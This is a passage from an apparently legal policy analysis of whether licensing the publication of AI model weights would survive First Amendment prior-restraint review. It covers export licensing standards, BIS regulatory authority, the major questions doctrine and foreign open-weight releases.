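| The model's answers favor a foreign government | Strict scrutiny, because the objection is to a viewpoint |

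The biological case is awkward because it is also among the strongest reasons for a control. The government could say it objects to the model's ability to tutor a novice and correct mistakes, which a textbook cannot do. A developer would answer that tutoring is speech. The government would have a simpler argument for controlling a specialized model that designs new biological sequences.

A licensing scheme with bad procedures might be unconstitutional even if its purpose is sound. The Ninth Circuit wrote that the government's purpose was "beside the point" when officials had unlimited discretion, because outsiders could not tell whether officials were judging a program's function or its author. Under the 2002 decision on park permits, the purpose matters more in determining which safeguards a scheme needs, but officials still cannot decide without standards.

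### Vagle's proposal and the export licensing system

Vagle thought it unclear whether weights are speech, but argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) that any regime that licenses them should have First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. Such a regime would be more likely to survive if a court later ruled that weights are speech, and developers would still have had a fairer process if it ruled otherwise.

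Ordinary export licensing falls well short of what the prior restraint cases would require of a license to publish weights, as the table shows.

| Issue | Ordinary export licensing | A license that meets the stricter cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Broad national security and foreign policy interests | Specific dangerous capabilities, with a stated level for each |
| Deadline | 90 days, with no limit after referral to the President | A fixed date, after which the developer may publish |
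| Court review | Mostly excluded by the 2018 export control act, except for constitutional claims | A prompt ruling by a judge |
| Burden of proof | The applicant has to obtain permission | The government has to justify the refusal, possibly by going to court first |

An is-informed letter would do worst on every count. The one Commerce sent to Anthropic in June 2026 applied "until further notice" and contained no test the company could pass. Anthropic wanted to sell access, not publish weights, but a similar letter forbidding publication would give a court an easy example of unlimited discretion.

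The deadline would be the hardest safeguard for the government to accept. Suppose a developer submits a model on March 1 under a 45-day limit, and on April 15 the testers still cannot tell whether it would help someone make a weapon. Letting the developer publish then would be irreversible, even if the model turned out to be dangerous. But if the testers can extend the limit whenever they are unsure, the deadline barely constrains them. A reasonable compromise would be to let them ask a judge for a short extension, as long as they show what they have found so far. The judge could review classified results in private.

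### What BIS could change by regulation

The constitutional barrier is separate from the regulatory one. BIS could end the exclusion for published weights by amending its own regulations, as it did for some gun files, but a new list entry like 4E091 would not be enough to end it.

Congress barred BIS from using its emerging-technology power on informational materials, so BIS would probably rely on its general power to control exports. Opponents would then argue that Congress never clearly authorized it to license publication. When the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, the Justices split over the "major questions doctrine", which requires "clear congressional authorization" for certain executive actions (Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine*). The dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs,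 according to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, a law review essay.

The 2018 act expressly covers exports of software and technology, so Commerce would have stronger statutory support than the President had for his tariffs. Commerce's difficulty would be that posting a file makes it available to Americans as well as foreigners. Congress could settle the question of statutory authority with a clearer law, as the ENFORCE Act's sponsors tried to do, but no statute can override the First Amendment. Even if a court ruled that weights are not speech, published weights would stay outside the EAR until BIS changed its regulations.

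### Weights published abroad

A license requirement for American developers would not bind a Chinese company that posts its weights from China. Such a company also could not invoke the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under it. If the US government tried to keep a Chinese model out, the constitutional claims would come from Americans who wanted to download, host or republish it. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas regardless of their source. The Supreme Court applied that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

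That right has limits. In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, relying on the government's concern about the collection of Americans' data. The government could defend a ban on hosted Chinese models in a similar way, but the defense would be weaker for a downloaded file, which an American company can run without sending any data to China. An American who modifies a Chinese model and posts the new version would also have their own claim as a publisher.

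Foreign releases would also affect an American developer's case. Under the test in *Junger*, the government must show that its rule would reduce the harm directly. If an American developer wants to publish a model no more dangerous than one already available from China, refusing a license achieves very little, and a judge could reasonably say so. If the American model can do something dangerous that no foreign open-weight model is likely to match for nine months, refusing a license gives defenders that time to prepare. The government would therefore need evidence about the best foreign models as well as the one it wanted to stop.
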